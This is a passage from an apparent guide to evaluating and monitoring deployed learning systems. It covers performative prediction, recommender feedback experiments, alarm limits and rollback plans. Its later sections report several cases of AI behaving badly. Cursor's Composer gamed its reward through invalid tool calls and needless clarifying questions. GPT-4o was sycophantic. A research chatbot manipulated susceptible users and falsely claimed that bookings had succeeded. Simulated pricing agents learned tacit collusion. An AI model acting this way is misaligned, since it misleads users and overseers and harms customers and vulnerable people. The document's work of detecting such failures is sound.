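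Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this in general terms. Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for its error on a case $Z$. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that it brings about itself:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = E_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

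A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_\theta E_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right], \qquad \theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_\theta E_{Z \sim D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

Retraining a stable model on the data it produced gives back the same model. That model may still not be optimal, because retraining compares models only on that data, and a different model would have produced different data.

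In the cookery example, predicting 20 is both stable and optimal, since the error is zero. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how stable and optimal predictions can differ, and the same mathematics applies to a school. Suppose strong pupils would pass an exam with probability 0.7 and weak pupils with probability 0.3 if nobody made predictions. Teachers see each pupil's predicted chance of passing and respond to it, so the pupil's real chance rises by 0.02 for every 0.1 the prediction is above 0.5 and falls by 0.02 for every 0.1 it is below.

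| Model | Strong pupils: predicted | Strong pupils: actual | Weak pupils: predicted | Weak pupils: actual | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.183 |

The optimal model makes exaggerated predictions. They are further from the pupils' real chances, but they push pupils closer to certain success or certain failure, which makes the results easier to predict. The model cuts a weak pupil's chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.23 and still counts as optimal, because optimality in this theory depends only on prediction error.

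*Performative Prediction*, a later review by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), distinguishes two ways to reduce this error. Learning fits the current data better, while steering moves the data to where the error is smaller. A reinforcement learning system can also steer, and steering that its designers did not intend is one form of reward gaming.

Retraining settles on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error function is suitably curved. In the cookery example, the gap between the prediction and 20 minutes halves every round. If people instead watched 1.5 extra minutes for each extra minute predicted, the predictions would keep growing until no time was left in the day. Stability is not always a good sign. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects this theory to language models that train repeatedly on generated text, which can lose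 some kinds of text altogether.

A prediction can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the example of heart disease, where a prediction can influence treatment and so change the patient's risk. Suppose a patient's risk is 30 percent without treatment, and each percentage point of predicted risk leads to enough treatment to lower the actual risk by half a point. Repeated retraining settles on a prediction of 20 percent, which matches the patient's risk with treatment, so the average error is again zero. A doctor who mistook 20 percent for the risk without treatment would treat the patient too little.

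Evaluators can't detect either effect from accuracy, so they have to vary the system and measure what changes. If the video service lowered the predicted viewing time from 20 minutes to 16 for a random group of users, those users would watch for 18 minutes instead of 20. The two-minute drop would show that changing the prediction changes actual viewing time by half as much.

### Tests for feedback effects

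The table lists six ways to look for feedback effects, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Test | What it separates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run holdout group | The effect of months on the system from seasonal and other outside changes | Some users miss a possible improvement, and engineers have to maintain two systems |
| Frozen version beside the live one | The effect of continued learning from the effect of the policy at launch | The frozen version becomes outdated, and its users may get worse service |
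| Separate training data for each group | An algorithm's own performance from what it gains from its rival's data | Each algorithm has less data to learn from |
| Switching the system off | Lasting changes from those that need the system's continued presence | Users lose the service |
| Audit from outside | The system's effects from the company's own account of them | Researchers have smaller samples and no control over the algorithm |
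| Simulation | One possible mechanism from another | The results depend on assumptions about how people behave |

Much of the field evidence comes from recommendation feeds. Learned systems rank these feeds, but they do not always use reinforcement learning. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues noted in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) that large social media sites mostly used ordinary machine learning on viewing histories, although Google was moving towards reinforcement learning. The feedback problem is similar, because both kinds of system train on behaviour that their earlier choices influenced.

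### Holdout groups and frozen versions

A few weeks of use usually show whether a system's long-run effect will be good or bad, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. At Netflix, teams would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months in 95 percent of 200 tests. The size of an effect is harder to predict. Pinterest's notification badges increased daily users by 7 percent at first, but the increase later shrank to 2.5 percent. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year.

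The exceptions often involve content quality, where early results can favor poor content that reduces use over the longer term. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that penalize clickbait and other poor content. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks but higher than in a holdout group after three months.

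Nobody knows how common such reversals are. The workshop's participants thought published work exaggerates their frequency because they make interesting stories. However, companies usually end tests early when the effects are very large and keep long holdouts for their most important changes, so their long tests are not a representative sample.

Comparisons with a holdout group also miss effects that reach everyone, such as the clickbait headlines that a recommender leads editors to write. If the system keeps learning during the experiment, the comparison measures the combined effect of every version that ran, not just the latest one.

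Adding a frozen version helps with the second problem. Suppose that after six months, people without an exercise app walk 6,000 steps a day, people with the version frozen at launch walk 6,200, and people with the version that kept learning walk 6,350. The launch policy then adds 200 steps a day, and the later learning adds another 150. If the frozen version added 300 steps in its first month, its users have probably become less responsive, because the policy has not changed. The drop could also be seasonal if the messages work better in some weather, so the comparison should ideally cover a full year.

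The live version may outperform the frozen one simply because it has adapted to new products, new users or the time of year, so its lead does not prove that it is reacting to its own effects. Comparing the two is most informative over a period in which little else changes.

### Separate training data

An A/B test of two learning algorithms can favor the worse one if both train on data from all users. Suppose one recommender tries out many new videos and would get 60 minutes of viewing a day if all users had it, while a cautious one would get 50. In a test with shared data, the cautious recommender can show its users the videos that succeeded with the other group without showing them the failures. The cautious recommender might then get 59 minutes and the other 57, leading the company to keep the cautious one.

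When two recommendation algorithms in an A/B test learn from each other's data, the test can distort their results. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They argue that a test should measure the feedback between an algorithm and its own users but block feedback between the two algorithms. In their simulation of 100 users and 1,000 items, an ordinary test made the worst-affected algorithm's take-up rate look nearly ten times as high as it would be without the other's data.

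They also found signs of the bias in a real test that showed more new content to users in randomly chosen countries. Among the other countries, engagement with new content was higher where people's viewing overlapped more with that of the chosen countries. This is consistent with data from one group changing the recommendations for the other. But it is a correlation, and countries with similar tastes may also share trends unrelated to the test.

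Training each algorithm only on its own group's data removes the leak but can introduce another bias, because having less data hurts some algorithms more than others. The problem is worst when the groups differ in size. If 5 percent of users get the new algorithm, it has one nineteenth as much data as the old one. A fairer test compares it with a copy of the old algorithm that also serves and learns from only 5 percent of users, and leaves all other users out of the comparison. Randomizing whole countries or groups of users with similar tastes avoids this loss of data, but it gives less precise estimates and some information still leaks between groups.

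### Switching off and checking for reversion

If behaviour returns to its old level after a system stops, the change probably depended on the system running. In a Spotify experiment, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) found large effects on how many podcasts people followed and how varied those podcasts were. The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared.

An effect that persists after an intervention ends is harder to interpret, because either the users or the model may have changed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to encourage late-night users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, users randomly assigned to the boost had 14.75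 percent higher late-night use and 2.18 percent higher total use than the other users. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender learning from the campaign that some users liked celebrity videos. It had rarely shown these users such videos before, so it had little evidence of their interest. Once the campaign supplied that evidence, the recommender showed them more. Changes in the content of users' feeds support this explanation.

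Because the recommender kept learning, removing the boost did not remove what it had learned from the campaign. The campaign may also have given people a new taste for celebrity videos, in which case the recommender was responding to a change in its users. A platform could tell these explanations apart by excluding the campaign's data from the recommender's training for a random half of the users who saw the videos. If their use stayed as high as the other half's, the change would be mainly in the users.

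### The X feed experiment

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the feed's effects, run without the company's cooperation. In 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 76 percent had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

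The experiment therefore measures the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off for those who started on the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with p-values in brackets.

| Measure | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.014) | −0.06 (0.081) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.016) | +0.04 (0.150) |
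| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.026) | 0.00 (0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.007) | +0.01 (0.773) |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.12 (0.004) | +0.02 (0.453) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 (0.824) | 0.00 (0.883) |

Switching the algorithm on moved political attitudes in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. If the algorithm had the same temporary effect on everyone, switching it off should have changed the combined measure by about −0.12. The observed change was +0.02, nearly three standard errors from that, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

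A likely reason is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations than the chronological feed did. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers also examined the posts these people would have seen on a chronological feed. The share from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout, so switching back would not have undone the change.

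This mechanism could also explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no effect on political attitudes. The experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had already been using it. The platforms' algorithms may also have had different effects.

The X experiment did not measure persistence directly, because its final survey reached people while they were still on their assigned feeds. Gauthier and colleagues instead infer persistence from the two comparisons and the changes in followed accounts. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react to an algorithm differently from people who had not. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits made little difference, but unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could still matter. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for people new to it, return a random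 half of them to the chronological feed after seven weeks, and survey everyone several months later.

Because the study was independent of X, the researchers had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and 85 percent said they mostly or always had. The sample was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling anyone. These limits make the size of the effect uncertain, but the random assignment still gives good evidence that switching the algorithm on changed attitudes in 2023.

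### Simulated users, diversity and opinion

Simulations can follow a feedback loop for years, which few experiments do. They can also test proposed fixes before deployment, though most fixes have not been tested even this way. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested methods on old data without updating the model.

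Studies of recommenders disagree about whether they make people's choices more or less varied, partly because researchers count different things. Suppose each of ten people listens to a different artist, and a recommender gets all of them to spend half their listening time on an eleventh. Everyone now hears two artists instead of one, so individual diversity has gone up. But the chance that two randomly picked plays feature the same artist has also risen, from 10 to 27.5 percent, which means collective diversity has gone down.

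Comparing people at one point in time can also give a different result from following them over time. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners using real purchase and listening records. They varied how often people accepted recommendations and retrained the recommender at intervals. At the end of the simulations, people who accepted more recommendations could have more varied choices than those who accepted fewer. But when the acceptance rate stayed fixed, each person's choices became less varied over time with every recommender tested.

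Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is an illusion, but their results don't show that the recommenders caused the decline. How often simulated people accepted recommendations mainly affected the level of diversity, not whether it rose or fell over time. When they chose for themselves, 80 percent of the options they considered came from generally popular items or their own past favourites. That rule could narrow their choices even without a recommender. A simulation in which nobody accepts any recommendations would settle whether the recommenders caused the decline.

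Simulations of opinion have a similar weakness. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, a user's opinion runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation $u$ that the user clicks on, the opinion becomes

$$x_k = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u$$

where $x_0$ is the user's original opinion. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.3$, someone who starts at −1 and clicks on a steady supply of content at +1 ends up at about 0.14, slightly in favour of what they had opposed. If the person stops clicking, the opinion drifts back to −1. That return is an assumption of the model, not a finding, and the X experiment gives some reason to doubt it.

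### Whether a changed preference is a harm

Even good evidence that a system changed what people want doesn't show whether the change was bad for them. Researchers assume different answers. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh subtract the distance between a user's final and original opinions from the user's welfare, so any change counts as a loss. Luo and colleagues see the recommender's adjustment after the sleep campaign as correcting a mistake, because it now gave people more of what they already liked.

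One argument for treating such changes as harms concerns consent. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues warn in their white paper that a system can anticipate and shape people's behaviour without asking them. Another is that satisfaction is a poor test of a system that influences the people who judge it. A service that cannot meet demanding tastes could raise its ratings by encouraging tastes that are easier to satisfy. This would be steering, as in the school example, where the optimal model made pupils more predictable.

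On the other hand, people change their preferences whenever they learn something. An exercise app that led its users to enjoy walking would be a success, even though it changed what they liked. People's original preferences also have no special authority, since they came from family, advertising and often earlier algorithms. For example, most participants in the X experiment were already using the algorithmic feed when it began. If every change counted as a harm, the safest recommender would show people only what they already liked.

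A more workable approach is to ask how the change came about and whether people endorse it. Suppose new users of a video service say they want to watch for at most an hour a day. Six months later they watch for two hours, and 70 percent say they are happy with that. The service meets their current standard but not their original one. An evaluator can report both results, then survey a random group of users again after a month away from the service. If far fewer of them still want two hours a day, the preference probably depended on continued exposure.

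The dispute matters less when people value an outcome, such as good sleep, regardless of their tastes in videos. The sleep campaign aimed to reduce unhealthy late-night use. Luo and colleagues measured use of the platform, but a record of how long and how well people slept would be better evidence of harm than any theory about their true preferences.

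## Monitoring a live system for reward gaming and harm

Tests before launch cannot cover everything a learning system will do, because its policy and its users change over time. Before launch, the team therefore needs to write a monitoring plan that states what to monitor, which readings should trigger an alarm, and who must respond. Some alarms will come from software faults and others from reward gaming, in which the algorithm raises its reward in a way the designers did not intend.

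For an exercise app with a holdout group, part of such a plan might look like this. The limits are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Problem it could reveal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per person per week | A fault or a policy that pesters people | More than 10 | Engineer on duty pauses that person's messages |
| Decisions made by the backup rule | The algorithm has stopped working | 5% in a day | Engineer repairs it the same day |
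| Days with no step data | People are taking their devices off | 3 points above the holdout group | Team freezes learning and investigates |
| People turning off notifications | Annoyance | 0.4 points above the holdout group in a week | Product lead restores the previous version |
| Steps among the least active fifth | Harm hidden by a good average | Below the holdout group for four weeks | Clinical lead reviews the policy |
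| Serious injuries while exercising | Direct harm | Any report | Clinical lead may stop the system at once |

Missing step data could have biased PEARL's results, and it can bias the algorithm in the same way if training leaves out days without data. The team should therefore log which data it discards and why, along with the records needed to rerun the algorithm.

### Checking that the algorithm runs as specified

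*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to catch software faults. It defines algorithm fidelity as protecting participants and keeping the trial's data usable, and it sorts problems by urgency into red, yellow and green. Red problems, such as an unreasonable number of prompts or a database that fails to save, affect participants or ruin data. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or personalizing. Green problems need only careful documentation, so that analysts can account for them later.

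Fallbacks, or backup procedures agreed in advance, can lower a problem's severity from red to yellow. Every morning, the tooth-brushing app Oralytics stored a new 70-day schedule of prompts on each participant's phone. When the algorithm crashed, the phone used the latest stored schedule. If new data arrived damaged, the system saved it but did not train on it.

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports problems in Oralytics and in the trial of MiWaves, the cannabis app. The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice and lost its database connection three times. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm did not receive this information and gave some people the treatments meant for others. The developers fixed this within a day. MiWaves also ran out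 of computer memory twice. The team then added an automatic warning, which later went off once.

Oralytics staff found another fault when a dashboard count showed that only a few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the program that collected its schedules had not waited long enough for them and had sent blank schedules to some phones.

Fidelity monitoring cannot show whether the specification was good. Oralytics, for example, followed its specification when it sent prompts to people who had already brushed their teeth.

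### Reward gaming in Cursor's coding model

Reward gaming is harder to spot than a crash because the software runs properly and the reward goes up. Cursor found two cases in Composer, the coding model it retrains every few hours on users' reactions. In the company's A/B test, users kept more edits and sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays were 10.3 percent shorter, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error.

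The first case involved tool calls, the structured instructions Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally dropped examples with invalid tool calls from the training data, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Training makes penalized responses less likely, which makes responses that escape the penalty more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

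In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the editing rate.

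A measure of quality can improve while users get fewer useful edits. Suppose users request 80 easy edits and 20 hard ones, and would keep 90 percent of the easy edits and 40 percent of the hard ones. They keep 80 edits out of 100. If the model replaces every hard edit with a question, they keep 72 out of 80. The share kept rises from 80 to 90 percent, but users have eight fewer useful edits. Any team that rewards a proportion should also track the count behind it. Cursor's published test results leave out that count.

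Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to sustain with real users. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but people who need working code will react badly, so each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. This is partly true, since programmers can run the code and Cursor usually hears from them within an hour. Simulations also create their own opportunities for cheating. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that a model can sometimes recognize a simulated environment and try tricks there. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* describes a later model that recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file during training scored by automatic tests.

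But Cursor's own two cases are evidence against the argument. Both arose with real users, and any annoyance those users felt did not correct the model, because the reward did not account for broken calls or unwritten code. Engineers discovered the second case from a falling edit rate. Jackson and colleagues say their argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and gaming occurs when it does not. Users can also react only to problems they notice, so a security flaw that surfaces after three months cannot lower a reward that Cursor collected within an hour.

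Chatbot users can themselves reward behavior that games the metric. When Meta trained its chatbot to attract heart reactions, the chatbot began to repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues had noticed that people often use a heart to close a conversation warmly. Before they trained on hearts, their model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of heart reactions across ten chatbot versions. That accuracy did not prevent the chatbot from later raising its score by saying goodbye.

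### Why a user trial missed the fault in GPT-4o

OpenAI had a more serious problem of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

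OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and it also tried the update on a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that these users preferred the update's responses and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

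OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not working as intended, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial could not detect the fault because it measured approval, which was also part of the model's training signal. If worse advice lowers the approval rate by 2 percentage points and flattery raises it by 5, the trial will show a gain of 3 points. A larger trial would measure that gain more precisely but would not separate the two effects. A short trial also ends before anyone learns how an impulsive decision turned out. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

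Individual users also had difficulty noticing the problem, because someone whose business idea is highly praised cannot tell that the model praises nearly every idea. The pattern became easier to see after the full release, when people shared examples publicly. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. A direct test would be to present the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and measure how much the model's verdict changes.

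In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) attributes the release to researchers' habit of trusting measurements over impressions. He rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose, and reports that staff who train model behaviour at the leading companies were not thinking about user retention. The Times investigation supports his first point but complicates his claim about retention, since the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure at OpenAI by that April.

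OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Testers' impressions will sometimes be wrong, so a company that relies on them should record them before it sees the user data and later check how often they were right.

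### Harm that averages hide

A system can serve most people well and still harm a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users and a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as drug use. The researchers made 2 percent of the users give good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the urge. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while behaving appropriately with the rest.

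Ordinary checks would probably miss this. If one conversation in 50 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 36 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

The obvious remedies did little or backfired. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. In another setting, where a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to falsely tell users that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped doing this and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

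The study shows that this can happen but does not measure how often. Language models played the users, and the users' descriptions usually hinted at who was gullible, although the result also held without those hints. The GPT-4o case has since shown that training partly on real users' approval can contribute to sycophancy in a live product, but it did not show that a model singled out susceptible people.

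Monitoring such people separately is still worthwhile. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Case reports cannot show how many of these crises would have happened anyway. But at the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not see the scale of the problem. It later estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

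A trial can detect changes in an outcome this rare if it measures that outcome. By the usual rule for sample size, about 34,000 users in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 0.07 to 0.14 percent. ChatGPT, with 800 million weekly users, could supply that many from a tiny share of its traffic. Measuring the outcome accurately is harder, because a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of users would produce about 14 false flags for every real case. Trained people would therefore have to read a sample of the flagged conversations.

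Before launch, teams should choose which subgroups to monitor, based on who might be harmed and where the system might behave differently. For a chatbot, these include its heaviest users, who had the worst mental and social outcomes on average in a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT. Teams should also group users by language, because Nie and colleagues found that Meta's chat characters sometimes answered Hindi messages in English.

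Comparing subgroups can also help a team find the cause of a problem. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. Responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. This led OpenAI to find that a reward for the personality had favoured metaphors about creatures. The habit had also spread to responses without the personality, so a team that monitored only responses with it would have missed part of the effect.

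Researchers have since developed ways to look for problems in realistic conversations before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes past conversations, has a new model write the next reply, and counts the misbehaviour. Across four releases in the GPT-5 series, this gave useful estimates of how often the models misbehaved after launch. The method works less well for very rare harms, which need separate tests, and it cannot show how months of use affect a person. Outsiders lack access to these private conversations, and *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public ones could take their place.

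### Setting alarm limits

An alarm has to be sensitive enough to catch real problems without going off so often that people ignore it. If a team checks 20 measures a day and raises an alarm whenever one has a p-value below 0.05, it should expect about one false alarm a day. A limit of three standard errors cuts this to about one every 19 days.

The limit for notifications in the exercise app's plan comes from this rule. Suppose 1 percent of people normally turn off notifications each week, and the treated and holdout groups each have 10,000 people. The difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, so the limit is about 0.4 points. In a subgroup with 500 people on each side, the limit would be 1.9 points, and the rate could more than double without an alarm. Combining eight weeks of data would lower the subgroup's limit to about 0.7 points. A single report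 of a serious injury should be enough to start a review, without waiting for statistical significance.

A team that releases new versions often should also compare the latest one with a much older one. A release every five hours means 144 releases in 30 days. If each release lowers a guardrail measure by 0.1 percent, the measure falls 13 percent in total, but comparing each version only with the previous one is unlikely to reveal the decline.

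An unusually good score can also be a warning. Before each release, Meta's chat team compared the new version with the old one using reward models, which predict which of two replies people would prefer. For version 12, a reward model trained on real users' conversations rated the new replies higher 70.7 percent of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 percent of the time. In the live test, engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. They now aim for a score of about 60 percent and treat anything above 65 percent, or a wide gap between the two models' scores, as a warning. The 65 percent limit is based largely on one failure, so it may not suit other systems. The gap is a more general warning, since a real improvement should usually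 score well on both models.

### Stopping the system and restoring an earlier version

The plan should name someone who can stop the system without first proving what caused the alarm. That person should not be judged by whether the reward goes up. Many clinical trials have a data and safety monitoring board to oversee participants' safety, and a company could give a similar group the power to halt a release. Stopping the system can also cause harm, for example if patients rely on it for reminders to take their medicine, so the plan should state what replaces the algorithm while it is off.

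A team also needs an earlier version it knows is acceptable. OpenAI described the GPT-4o version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Saving only the last few versions would be risky for a system like Composer, because a gradual fault could be present in all of them. The team should keep older versions, run the current guardrail tests on them, and practise switching back.

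Even after a team restores an earlier model, the fault can return if the next round of training uses data that the faulty version produced. OpenAI removed the reward that led its models to mention goblins and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit. A team that logs which version produced each training example can remove the affected data before retraining.

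## Measuring market effects when competing firms' algorithms learn

A ride-hailing company can measure interference on its own platform by switching a whole city between two dispatch algorithms. It can't measure interference from a competitor this way, because it can't switch the competitor's algorithm. Economists have studied this problem most closely in pricing. Two petrol stations in a small town may each use software that learns which prices earn the most profit, and each program's results depend on the other station's prices.

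Write $Y(w_1, w_2)$ for the average profit margin in the town, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 1 for a station that uses the software and 0 for one that does not. The effect on the market is

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$$

Suppose the margin is 11 cents a litre when both stations use the software and 8 cents otherwise. If the first owner tests the software while the rival sets prices by hand, the owner compares $Y(1,0)$ with $Y(0,0)$ and finds no effect. If the second owner tests it later, that owner compares $Y(1,1)$ with $Y(1,0)$, finds a gain of 3 cents, and will probably conclude that the software is good at pricing. Neither test alone can show that the gain requires both stations to use the software. Customers pay the extra 3 cents, but both owners would count it as a success because the software's reward is profit.

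The main concern is tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without any agreement because a firm that cut its price would end up worse off once the others reacted. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so firms whose software learned to do this might not be breaking the law.

### Two learning sellers in a simulated market

In a simulation, researchers can control every seller. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers that set their prices at the same moment, receive their profits, and repeat this many thousands of times. Each unit costs 1 to make, and seller $i$ sells

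$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1 + e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}$$

The cheaper seller therefore wins most customers but not all, and more people buy nothing when both prices are high. If each seller chose the most profitable price given the other's and ignored later rounds, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93.

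Each seller uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from charging price $a$ in state $s$, where the state is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. After each period, the algorithm updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

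Here $R$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ the new state and $\alpha$ the learning rate. In period $t$, the algorithm picks a price at random with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ and otherwise charges the price with the highest estimate. With $\beta = 10^{-5}$, it still picks 37 percent of its prices at random after 100,000 periods. The two programs cannot communicate, and they start with no knowledge of the market.

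Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated markets for each combination of settings. They treated a market as settled once neither algorithm's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods, which took about 850,000 periods with mid-range settings. They summarized the result with the profit-gain index:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{observed profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

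If competitive profit is 20, monopoly profit 30 and observed profit 28, the index is 8/10, or 0.8. In the simulations, it averaged between 0.7 and 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. Because the index measures profit, it can be high even when prices are well below the monopoly level. In this market, the index is 0.85 when both sellers charge about 1.77, which is 20 percent above the competitive price and about two thirds of the way from there to the monopoly price.

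The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It dropped below 0.6 when a competitor entered and left the market at random.

### What happens after a price cut

An algorithm might charge high prices only because it never learned that undercutting is profitable, so high prices alone are not evidence of collusion. To distinguish collusion from this failure to learn, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period to the level that would maximize its profit in that period. The other algorithm continued to follow its learned policy.

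The other algorithm responded by cutting its own price. When both sellers had settled at 1.78, for instance, it cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the seller that cut its price earned less profit than if it had left the price alone. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further before they recovered, which looks like punishment and is hard to explain as a simple drift back to the old level.

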